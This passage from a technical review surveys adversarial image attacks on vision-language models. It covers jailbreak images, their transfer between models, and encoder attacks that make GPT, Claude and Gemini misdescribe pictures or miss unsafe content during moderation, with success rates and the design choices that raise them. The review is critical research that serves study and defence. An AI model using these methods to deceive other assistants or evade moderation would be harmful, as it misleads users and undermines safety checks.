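The rival explanation concerns the search for the image. The search looks for an image with low loss, meaning one on which the attack works. It might end in a wide region of similar images that all have low loss, or in a very narrow one. The loss for each image is somewhat different on another model, so an image from the middle of a wide region would probably still have low loss there, while an image from a narrow region would not.

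*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small changes would break jailbreak images built on LLaVA 1.5. When the researchers shifted the pixel values by 0.03 in the direction that most quickly undid the attack, the loss rose from almost zero to more than 0.28, and the attack failed. To imitate switching to another model, they also kept the image fixed and changed the model's weights. A change of 0.0002 was enough to break the attack.

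The pixel test is weaker evidence than it sounds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.03 is nearly 8 steps out of 255, a quarter of the attack's own limit. Altering an ordinary picture by that much in the worst possible direction can also change a model's answer, which is why adversarial images exist. The weight test bears more directly on transfer, although the weights of two independently trained models differ by far more than the small change it tests.

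To find what the images relied on, Lin and colleagues also blended the internal vectors for a jailbreak image with those for a natural picture, one layer at a time. Near the end of the language model, the attack still worked when natural vectors made up 40% of the blend, but at the 11th layer it worked only when they made up less than 10%. As the search went on, the images also came to depend on high-frequency detail, the fine pixel-to-pixel variation that carries little of a picture's meaning. Eventually, removing a single band of this detail stopped the attack.

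The paper's remedy penalizes both kinds of dependence. On AdvBench, it raised the success rate from 35.19% to 43.84% on a later LLaVA model, from 29.81% to 35.96% on Idefics3 and from 25.58% to 27.88% on InstructBLIP. Tests on these models averaged roughly 13 to 79 queries per request, so the attacker evidently had many attempts. If fragility were the only problem, correcting it would probably have raised the success rates more.

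### UltraBreak's broader target

Cui and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt with UltraBreak, the method behind the single-surrogate transfer described earlier. It changes both which images the search can produce and which output it aims for.

The constraints on the image discourage solutions that depend on exact pixels. The method repeatedly moves, rotates and resizes the pattern during the search, so the pattern has to work at many positions, angles and sizes. It also penalizes large differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths out fine noise. The resulting images contain shapes resembling letters. Cui and colleagues argue that many VLMs recognize these shapes because their developers train them to read text in pictures.

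The standard attack rewards the surrogate only for giving high probability to one exact sequence of tokens. If the target response begins with "Sure", a model about to say "Certainly" earns no credit for being close. UltraBreak instead averages the surrogate's word vectors, weighted by the probability it gives each word, and compares the result with a blend of vectors from the rest of the target response:

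loss at position t = 1 − cos(μₜ, eₜ)

Here μₜ is the surrogate's averaged vector and eₜ is the blended target. The loss falls as the two vectors point in more similar directions, so the search can succeed with any of several wordings.

The team removed each part in turn to see what it contributed. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the surrogate, Qwen2-VL, and on average across four other open models. SafeBench is a second set of harmful requests.

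| Version of the attack | SafeBench: surrogate | SafeBench: other models | AdvBench: surrogate | AdvBench: other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request, no image | 15.87 | 40.79 | 10.19 | 25.48 |
| Softer target only | 89.84 | 51.99 | 63.27 | 29.86 |
| Image constraints only | 72.38 | 55.80 | 57.69 | 40.15 |
| Both | 81.59 | 71.83 | 72.69 | 57.64 |

The second row clearly shows overfitting. Without the constraints, the image did very well on SafeBench requests when tested on its own surrogate, but it added only about 4 points on AdvBench when tested on the other models. On that same test, the constraints alone added about 15 points, and the two changes together added about 32.

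The models behind these averages differed widely. On AdvBench, the image raised Qwen2.5-VL's compliance rate from 0.38% to 35.77%, while LLaVA 1.6 complied with 91.15% of the reworded requests before it saw any image. On SafeBench, the full attack raised GLM-4.1V's rate by only 20 points, from 46.03% on the original requests to 66.03%. The image's effect looked larger because the rewording alone had lowered the rate to 7.62%.

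Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smoother loss surface. When they plotted the loss along two random directions in image space, the exact-token loss had sharp spikes and scattered low points, while the softer loss had broad basins. However, the ablation only partly supports this explanation. The team says the constraints make the surface more irregular and the search harder, yet they improve transfer more than the softer target does. A smooth surface seems to help the search find a good image, while the constraints seem to determine whether that image depends on anything other models share.

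The results on commercial models were much weaker. The team used less harmful requests, partly to avoid being blocked by the providers. The first three models in the table are small and inexpensive, and the last two were frontier models at the time.

| Commercial model | No attack (%) | UltraBreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.00 | 38.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.00 | 42.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.00 | 16.00 |
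| GPT-5 | 24.00 | 26.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.00 | 20.00 |

Nearly all of these figures are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each model was tested on about 50 requests, so the gain on GPT-5 may come from a single answer. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the image from that of the rewording, so some of the increase on the three smaller models may come from the text. Cui and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to frontier models to the difference in size between those models and their surrogate. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and declined with a larger target. They lacked the computing power to try a surrogate of frontier size.

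Even where UltraBreak works, it would not help the kettle seller much, because its image is an abstract pattern on a blank background rather than a lightly altered photograph, and the attacker also writes the user's request. A simpler attack called FigStep prints an unfinished list in the picture and asks the model to complete it. On SafeBench, FigStep's success rate averaged 66.54% across five other open models, compared with 71.05% for UltraBreak. FigStep needs no surrogate, though it does need a new picture for every request.

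### Other recent attempts

In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) tried to stop safety instructions from influencing the model's response. A language model's attention mechanism determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They kept the usual loss for a harmful response and added terms that lower attention to the start of the prompt, which contains system instructions and role markers, and raise attention to the image. On LLaVA 1.5, the share of attention on the start of the prompt fell from 34.2% with a clean image to 6.1% with the adversarial one, while the image's share rose from 8.9% to 80.5%.

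This worked well on models the team could inspect. On Qwen-VL, it succeeded on 94.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 68.8% for Qi and colleagues' method. The team then sent images built on Qwen-VL to three commercial models, but the paper gives two sets of results for those tests.

| Commercial model | Qi and colleagues' method (%) | Attention attack, appendix (%) | Attention attack, main text (%) |
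|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 17.0 | 52.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.9 | 29.6 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.6 | 34.8 | 54.8 |

The appendix figures are more credible because they match the averages of the four sets of requests listed beside them. The paper does not explain the higher figures in the main text.

Even the lower figures are puzzling, because an image that fails on its own surrogate after a small change seems unlikely to work on an unrelated model. On Qwen-VL, the surrogate, light JPEG compression cut the success rate from 92% to 6%, and shrinking the image by a tenth and enlarging it again cut it to 10%. Mild random noise, however, left it at 91%. This pattern fits Lin and colleagues' finding about fine detail, which compression and resizing remove. Ordinary compliance doesn't fully explain the lower figures, since the same commercial models answered far fewer requests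 accompanied by Qi and colleagues' image.

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, report much stronger transfer between open models. They estimated gradients by making small random changes to the image and comparing the resulting losses, rather than computing the gradients directly. An image built on MiniGPT-4 led LLaVA to produce toxic continuations 61.52% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the gradient-based image in Qi and colleagues' study. Random changes should favour broad regions of low loss over narrow ones, so this would be good evidence for the overfitting explanation if the result held up.

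There are reasons for caution, though. LLaVA's rate was almost the same whether the image came from MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP or LLaVA itself, and it barely changed with the perturbation budget. An image that exploited something about its surrogate should work best on that surrogate. The no-attack rates for all three models are also identical to those Qi and colleagues published in 2023, which suggests that Guan and colleagues reused them. If so, some of the apparent effect could come from differences between the two test setups. Testing a picture of random noise under the same conditions would help show how much of the effect comes from the attack.

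Images can overfit to a prompt as well as to a model, which matters to a seller who cannot know what the customer will ask. In *Say What I Want! Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision Language Models*, Fu, Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training on questions with very different meanings, which makes the updates to the image unstable. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) address both kinds of overfitting in *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models*. They separate the adversarial pattern from the original picture's content, then strengthen the statistical link between the pattern and the model's output while weakening the link to the original content. They aim to mislead the model's perception rather than make it write a chosen sentence. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*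 (2026) describes a method that does not rely on one fixed surrogate objective, and reports effective attacks on GPT-5 and Grok-4.

### Which explanation fits better

Overfitting fits the results on open models better than differences between the models' private vectors do. UMK, an older attack, worked on its surrogate but failed to transfer. Cui and colleagues tested UltraBreak, which searches differently, with the same surrogate and target models, including their projectors, and it did transfer. The differences between private vectors therefore can't be an absolute barrier.

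But a narrow version of the overfitting explanation, in which jagged loss surfaces cause all the failures, is less convincing. Lin and colleagues gained little by flattening the surface, and UltraBreak's most useful component makes it rougher. Schaeffer and colleagues' ensemble results also fit this version poorly. Optimizing on eight models at once should have discouraged solutions that work on only one of them, yet the images failed on every model outside the ensemble. Eight models may be too few, or they may share quirks that other models lack.

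Gupta and colleagues' work helps explain what the images overfit to. The standard attack can exploit any feature of the path from pixels to language model, and that path differs between VLMs, especially at the projector. UltraBreak's constraints seem to push the search towards patterns that many VLMs recognize, such as letter-like shapes. If a model reads such an image somewhat like writing, the image would behave more like text, which Gupta and colleagues expect to transfer. This would reconcile the two explanations, but nobody has measured whether UltraBreak's images produce more similar vectors in different models than ordinary jailbreak images do.

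An attacker may also be able to make the surrogate more like the target. Angell and colleagues trained one open language model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The two models' representations became more similar, and jailbreaks built on the imitator worked better on the original. An attacker can collect such answers from a commercial model too, but the experiment involved only text, and it is unclear whether training a surrogate to imitate a VLM's answers would make the two models' image vectors more similar.

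UltraBreak's approach has a further drawback for instruction injection, because part of its improvement comes from accepting many different wordings, and a kettle seller needs an exact web address. The exact-token loss does specify the address, but it overfits badly.

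## How do images built on open encoders change what commercial models see?

An attacker who doesn't need an assistant to produce exact wording can use an encoder attack, for instance to make it describe a steel kettle as a copper one. These images work on GPT, Claude and Gemini far more often than images from whole-model attacks. They change the model's description of the picture, but none of the experiments in this section tested whether a model would obey an instruction hidden in the picture.

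### Matching a target picture

The attacker first chooses a target picture, xₜ, that shows what the model should report. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, give the general objective behind most recent methods, written here with cosine as the measure of similarity:

maximize over δ: (1/M) Σᵢ cos( Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(xₜ) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

E₁ to E_M are M open encoders, and Eᵢ(xₜ) is the vector that encoder i computes for the target picture. The attacker searches for a perturbation that brings the altered picture's vector close to the target's, on average across the encoders.

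The formula includes neither the user's question nor the text the model should write, so the seller doesn't have to guess what the customer will ask. It also avoids the modality gap, because it compares one picture with another rather than with text. But the attacker can only target things a picture can show. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, note that forcing a closed model to output an exact description is intractable, so attackers find a picture that fits the description and imitate it.

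*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an altered photograph of a pizza that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described in terms of elephants and their natural surroundings. The researchers uploaded it through the ordinary browser versions of the three assistants.

### Why separately trained encoders might agree

Gupta and colleagues' theory seems to predict that such an attack should fail, since it targets vectors that are private to each model. But the objective never compares vectors from two different encoders. It compares two pictures inside the same encoder, and that comparison survives the rotation in their toy example. If a second encoder's vectors are the first encoder's multiplied by a rotation matrix R, then:

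cos( R·E(x + δ), R·E(xₜ) ) = cos( E(x + δ), E(xₜ) )

If two encoders' vectors differ only by a rotation, an altered picture that matches the target picture in one encoder matches it equally well in the other, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. The attacked system's language model is trained on its own encoder's vectors, so it would describe the altered picture much as it describes the target picture. The encoders therefore only need to place the same pictures close together, and don't need to give each picture the same vector.

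Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, so their agreement has to be measured. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotation, to compare two CLIP encoders with the encoders inside two open VLMs, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5, on 1,000 captioned photographs. Some pairs of slightly earlier layers, for example between the larger CLIP encoder and InternVL, agreed more than the final layers, which most attacks use. Encoders that agree on ordinary photographs may still disagree on altered ones.

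Li and colleagues suggest that the overlap arises because all image models have to identify the main objects in a picture, whatever data they were trained on, and so are most likely to share the features that represent those objects.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They built images on one encoder at a time and scored how well each image transferred to the others. On one standard CLIP encoder, images built on other CLIP encoders scored 0.45 to 0.57, while images built on DINOv2, an encoder that learns from pictures without captions, scored 0.31 to 0.41. When the test encoder was DINOv2, images built on CLIP scored 0.11 to 0.24, and those built on other sizes of DINOv2 scored 0.32 and 0.45. So encoders share exploitable features, and they share more when their training was similar.

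### From Bard to M-Attack

AttackVLM introduced targeted transfer attacks on VLMs in 2023, using CLIP and a related open model, BLIP, as surrogates. Its developers found that matching a picture to another picture worked better than matching it to text, and later methods also matched pictures to pictures. The same year, Dong and colleagues attacked Google's Bard chatbot using an ensemble of surrogates. Their method, SSA-CWA, varies the picture's frequency content while searching for a perturbation in a flat region of low loss that the surrogates share. Li and colleagues report that it succeeded on Bard 22% of the time and that Bard rejected the image another 5% of the time.

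Neither method worked well on later models. Li and colleagues tested both on 100 pairs of source and target pictures with a budget of 16/255, along with AnyAttack, which trains a network to generate perturbations, and their own method, M-Attack. The model under attack captioned the altered picture and the target picture, and a judging model scored the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. The team counted scores above 0.3 as successes. In the judge's instructions, the lowest scores in that range meant "related but not highly similar". The table gives success rates in percent.

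| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (best of three encoders) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SSA-CWA | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| AnyAttack | 42 | 48 | 23 |
| M-Attack | 95 | 78 | 29 |

M-Attack also reached 95% on GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. These results support the paper's headline claim of more than 90%, but the rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 37%. On a larger set of 1,000 pictures, the rate was somewhat lower on GPT-4o, at 86.8%, and fell to 19.4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A success here means that GPT-4o described roughly the wrong scene, though it still followed its user's request to describe the picture.

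The idea for M-Attack came from studying how earlier attacks failed. Their perturbations looked like evenly spread noise, and the models often seemed to detect something odd without identifying it. When those attacks failed, GPT-4o and Claude gave vague answers such as "blurry" or "abstract" in 6% to 29% of cases, and Gemini did so in 45% to 76%.

M-Attack changes only how the perturbation is updated. For each update, it cuts a random crop from the altered picture, enlarges the crop to full size, and matches it to the target picture or to a crop of the target. Every region therefore has to carry part of the target's content by itself. Because the crops overlap most in the middle, the perturbation builds up there and starts to form recognizable shapes.

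When the team stopped cropping the altered picture, most attacks failed, but cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the altered picture also worked reasonably well, but changing its colours did not. Matching the two whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success on commercial models. This is the overfitting described in the previous section, and random crops seem to reduce it much as random movements and rotations do in UltraBreak.

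### Steadier gradients and matched patches

A drawback of random crops is that the gradients, which the attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel, are inconsistent from one update to the next. Two crops that share most of their pixels should produce similar gradients for those pixels, but Zhao and colleagues, a team that includes several of M-Attack's developers, found that the cosine similarity between them was almost zero.

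The encoder's patch grid explains much of this. CLIP's vision transformers divide every image along a fixed grid, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Gradients from an older type of network without a patch grid stayed consistent when crops overlapped heavily.

M-Attack-V2, the team's revised method, averages the gradients from several crops before each update. The team models each crop's gradient as a shared part that helps with every crop plus a leftover part specific to that one. If the leftover part has variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between the leftovers of different crops, then for K crops:

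variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)·ρσ²

With ρ = 0.1, for example, four crops lower the limit to 0.325σ², about a third of the original. Each additional crop helps less, because the limit never falls below 0.1σ². In practice the similarity between successive gradients rose only to about 0.2, but this was enough to improve the attack considerably.

Cropping the target image shifts the goal, and a bad crop might show only background, so M-Attack-V2 also leaves the target nearly whole and adds a few pictures of similar things as extra targets. A seller, for example, might use several photographs of copper kettles. Hu and colleagues (2025), who tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, had also explored multiple target images and additional transformations, according to Shahgir and colleagues. When Zhao and colleagues removed both the averaging and the extra targets, success fell by 26 percentage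 points on GPT-6 Luna and 19 on GPT-6 Astra.

FOA-Attack starts from a different weakness. An encoder computes a vector for every patch as well as one for the whole picture, and M-Attack uses only the latter. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, explain how their earlier method uses the rest. It sorts the patch vectors of each picture into a small number of groups, then looks for the cheapest way to pair the groups up:

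minimize over P: Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

Here aᵢ is the centre of group i in the altered picture, bⱼ is the centre of group j in the target, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the matching that links them. This is an optimal transport problem, named after moving goods at the lowest total cost. The attack then adjusts the pixels to bring the paired groups closer. It also keeps matching the two pictures as wholes.

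FOA-Attack improved on M-Attack, but by less than M-Attack-V2 did. In Nie and colleagues' tests on ten commercial models, the average success rate was 36.2% for M-Attack, 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 65.5% for M-Attack-V2, this time with a success threshold of 0.5. M-Attack-V2 used one more surrogate model than the other two attacks, which may explain part of its lead.

### What each encoder contributes

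M-Attack and FOA-Attack use the same three versions of CLIP as surrogates. Two are base-sized encoders, CLIP-B/16 and CLIP-B/32, with patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. The third, CLIP-G/14, is much larger, has 14-pixel patches, and was trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions. M-Attack-V2 adds a version of CLIP-B/32 trained on LAION.

Li and colleagues report that using a single encoder instead of the ensemble cut success by about 40%. They also removed the three encoders one at a time, with these results (in percent):

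| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95 | 78 | 26 |
| Without CLIP-B/32 | 91 | 81 | 3 |
| Without CLIP-B/16 | 85 | 76 | 17 |
| Without CLIP-G/14 | 66 | 39 | 17 |

Claude's figure in the first row is slightly below the earlier 29% because the 29% came from the main test, where the team tuned the search separately for Claude. GPT-4o and Gemini depended most on CLIP-G/14, while Claude depended almost entirely on CLIP-B/32, which had little or no effect on the other two.

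Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they built images on pairs of encoders with matching patch sizes:

| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94 | 92 | 6 |
| Two DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91 | 81 | 5 |
| Two CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96 | 91 | 16 |
| Two CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79 | 59 | 70 |

Images built on almost any pair of encoders worked against GPT-4o. Even a pair of DINOv2 encoders, which are trained without captions, succeeded 91% of the time. Only the pair with large patches worked against Claude 3.7, and it did about as well as the full four-encoder ensemble, which succeeded 67% of the time. Tests using only small-patch encoders would have made Claude seem nearly immune.

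Li's team thinks that large patches preserve a picture's overall structure while small ones add fine detail, and that Claude relies more on the structure. This is a guess, since Anthropic has not described Claude's encoder. An attacker with no feedback would therefore do well to mix patch sizes, as Zhao's team did when choosing its ensemble.

These ensembles contain only two to four models, but their attacks transfer, while those built on Schaeffer and colleagues' ensembles of eight complete VLMs did not. The number of surrogates can't explain that difference. The attacks have different goals, and changing roughly what a model sees in an image transfers much more easily than making it comply with a harmful request.

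### Does a different kind of encoder help?

If encoders with similar training share weaknesses, adding a different kind should push the search towards features that are more widely shared. MPCAttack, a method from early 2026, follows this reasoning. It combines three CLIP encoders with DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open VLM. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 on that set, on their own four CLIP encoders, and on everything together:

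| Surrogates for M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four CLIP | 60 | 61 | 76 |
| Three CLIP, DINOv2 and InternVL3 | 74 | 62 | 81 |
| Four CLIP, DINOv2 and InternVL3 | 73 | 75 | 83 |

Adding the two new encoders to the four CLIP encoders raised success by 7 to 14 points, but the middle row makes the cause less clear. On Astra, the whole improvement seems to come from the new encoders, since adding the fourth CLIP encoder to them made no difference. On Sol, neither the new encoders nor the fourth CLIP encoder helped much without the other. Each figure is based on 100 pictures, so differences of a few points could be chance. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, every set of encoders already succeeded at least 95% of the time, so those results can't help show what caused the improvement.

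Nobody in these studies added two more CLIP encoders as a comparison, so some of the gain may come from having six surrogates instead of four. The closest thing to a fair test is swapping one encoder for another, which keeps the number of surrogates the same. When Zhao's team replaced CLIP-G/14 with DINOv2 in the four-encoder set, success fell from 99% to 98% on GPT-4o, from 97% to 96% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 67% to 63% on Claude 3.7. Li and colleagues tried BLIP-2's encoder in place of another CLIP encoder, which helped on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but hurt on Claude 3.5.

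A different kind of encoder therefore seems to help against the newest GPT models, but it isn't reliably better than another CLIP encoder. How the attacker uses the encoders can matter more. Nie and colleagues kept M-Attack's three CLIP encoders and raised the average on ten commercial models from 36.2% to 77.1%. MPCAttack, which uses a more varied set of encoders, averaged 64.6%.

Their method, O-Attack, matches the altered picture to the target at several late layers of each encoder, following the CKA results above. It also pulls the picture towards captions of the target and away from captions of the original. During the search, O-Attack randomly switches off parts of the encoders so that each update uses a slightly different surrogate. On six of the commercial models, success fell from 81.4% to 71.2% without this randomness, and to 64.2% without the captions.

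O-Attack also penalizes perturbations whose similarity scores vary across the surrogate encoders. Suppose one perturbation gives similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three encoders and another gives 0.7 on all three. Both average 0.7, but O-Attack subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is 0.08 for the first and 0 for the second, so the second scores higher.

By comparison, changing the weight given to each encoder brings only small gains. Jia and colleagues tested several weighting rules on six commercial models. Equal weights averaged 80.0% and random weights 81.7%. Their own rule, which favours encoders whose similarity to the target has recently improved, averaged 85.5%.

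### Results on newer models

That weighting rule belongs to IAU-FOA, the successor to FOA-Attack that Jia and colleagues published in October 2026. IAU-FOA makes two main changes. FOA-Attack must match every group of patches to something in the target, even blank background with no counterpart there, and IAU-FOA relaxes this requirement when the best available match is poor. It also brightens, darkens and tints copies of the altered picture during the search, to imitate the unknown processing that a commercial service may apply.

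The team tested MPCAttack on 1,000 image pairs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. All the methods in the table used the same five surrogate encoders as MPCAttack, so the differences in results come from the methods, not the encoders.

| Commercial model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9 | 29.6 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
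| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 47.4 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 58.1 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2 | 34.2 | 50.6 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 34.0 | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |

The changes in brightness and colour raised the success rate the most. Without them, the average on a smaller set of pictures fell from 85.5% to 67.5%, while requiring every group to be paired again lowered it only to 81.2%. In August 2026 the team tested newer models and measured success rates of 55.7% to 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

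Zhao and colleagues tested the next generation of models in October. They used 100 pairs and the looser threshold of 0.3, so their figures can't be compared directly with those above.

| Commercial model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 44 | 60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 45 | 61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 22 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 87 | 97 |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
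| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 92 | 95 |

Some of these numbers are unreliable, because elsewhere the same paper gives M-Attack-V2 68% on Astra and 58% on Luna for what appears to be the same setting. The team's larger test, with 1,000 pairs, is a better guide. In that test, M-Attack-V2 reached 53% on Astra, 52% on Sol, 61% on Luna, 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% on Grok 4.7.

Claude models resisted M-Attack better than GPT models in 2025, but the order has since reversed. The attack succeeded on 95% of pictures with GPT-4o and 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on 40% with GPT-6 Astra and 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different models judged the results, but that could hardly explain such large changes in opposite directions. One model's resistance to these images evidently doesn't reliably predict that of the company's next model, and Claude's early resistance may have been a side effect of its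 design rather than a deliberate defence.

The newest tests, from November 2026, include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Shahgir and colleagues trained a network called SPARK to produce a perturbation for any pair of pictures almost at once, which existing attacks can then refine. Starting from SPARK's output raised the success rate of PRAFAttack, the strongest earlier method they tried, by 4.4 points on those three models. On six open VLMs, SPARK's perturbations succeeded 54.9% of the time without refinement, beating MPCAttack with about a hundredth of the computation. A seller with thousands of product photographs could therefore alter them all with little computation. The researchers also suggest using the perturbations to stop automated scrapers from reading pictures.

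### How visible and how fragile the changes are

Most of these results depend on the 16/255 budget. With 8/255, M-Attack-V2 reached 44% to 51% on the three GPT-6 models and 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but with 4/255 it reached at most 20% on any of them. Zhao and colleagues also showed people a mix of clean and altered pictures and asked which were altered. At 16/255, participants recognized 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected about 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they recognized 27% of the altered pictures. Participants knew that some pictures had been altered, whereas an ordinary shopper would not be looking for alterations.

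Encoder attacks also survive JPEG compression, which defeated most of Li, Ren and Zhu's jailbreak images. Jia and colleagues found that compression lowered IAU-FOA's average on six commercial models only from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with a typical value from its surroundings, lowered it to 60.5%, and a network trained to clean up altered pictures to 58.7%. JPEG compression removes fine detail, so these attacks evidently rely more on coarser shapes, and different encoders are also more likely to respond to those in the same way.

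### What a false description can do

Captioning is an easy test, and a customer would ask something more specific. Nie and colleagues therefore altered pictures with known questions and answers to resemble unrelated targets. Six commercial models averaged 60.7% accuracy on the clean pictures and 16.1% on those altered with O-Attack, even though O-Attack hadn't used the questions when altering them. Accuracy treats all wrong answers the same, so it doesn't measure how often the answer matched the target.

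The same team showed that a false description can do harm without containing any instruction. They altered violent, sexual and otherwise unsafe pictures, then asked models whether each one was unsafe. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models were still doing the moderation task they had been given, but they misread what the pictures showed. One model described a violent picture as people walking near a wall.

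More reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from adversarial images. O-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time when the model answered directly and 70% when it reasoned at high effort. Li and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart probably share the same vision components, so the reasoning starts from the same misreading of the image. OpenAI's o3 can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, it flagged the central area as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but still gave a final answer close to the attacker's target.

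## How do the reported success rates hold up under stricter tests?

Almost all the success rates for encoder attacks depend on a judging model, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the attacked model's description of the altered picture matches its description of the target. Many papers set the threshold for success at a lenient 0.3.

### What the judge accepts

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) print the judge's full instructions in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. A score between 0.3 and 0.5 means the descriptions share only a general theme. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means they share a subject, though details may be missing, and one between 0.8 and 0.9 means they share a subject and describe it in closely related terms. The instructions also tell the judge to ignore fine details.

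Suppose the target picture shows a copper kettle, which the assistant describes as "a polished copper kettle on a gas stove". If it describes the altered picture as "a kitchen counter with pots and a bowl of fruit", the judge could reasonably give 0.3, because both are kitchen scenes. To score 0.8, the description would have to be something like "a shiny copper kettle heating on a stovetop". Both answers count as successes at a threshold of 0.3, but only the second helps the kettle seller, because the first doesn't mention a kettle.

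This scoring would also work badly for the seller's goal. An unaltered photograph of a steel kettle might score 0.5 against a picture of a copper one, because both show kettles. The benchmarks avoid this problem by pairing pictures at random, so they measure whether an attack can replace a whole scene, not whether it can change one property of a product.

Even random pairs sometimes resemble each other. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has no row for unaltered pictures in its tables, but four older attacks that barely work provide much the same baseline. On six commercial models, these attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, and up to 9% of the time at 0.3. So a few percentage points of any result at 0.3 may be due to chance.

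On one open model, Gemma 3, the same four attacks were counted as successful 54% to 68% of the time at a threshold of 0.3. Even at 0.9, the weak AttackVLM scored 10%, compared with 7.7% for the much stronger M-Attack. Gemma may have described many altered and target pictures in similar terms for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

### Raising the threshold

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* presents an attack called VISTA, which concentrates the perturbation on the regions that most affect a model's answers. The table shows how its success rate (in percent) changes with the threshold.

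| Threshold | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 85 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 59 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 40 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 29 | 7 |

On Claude, 39 of the 70 successes scored below 0.5, which means they shared only a theme with the target. This version of VISTA also sends the target model 121 queries per picture to find the important regions, so these figures don't measure pure transfer. A second version queries an open model instead, as the seller would have to. It reached 93%, 81% and 64% at the 0.3 threshold.

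Two other papers test pure transfer on 1,000 image pairs. The percentages below are for FRA-Attack, Yuan and colleagues' method, which filters fine detail out of the gradients.

| Threshold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72.3 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 84.4 | 92.9 |
| 0.5 | 46.9 | 44.5 | 76.8 | 72.9 | 50.8 | 67.4 |
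| 0.7 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 32.5 | 45.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

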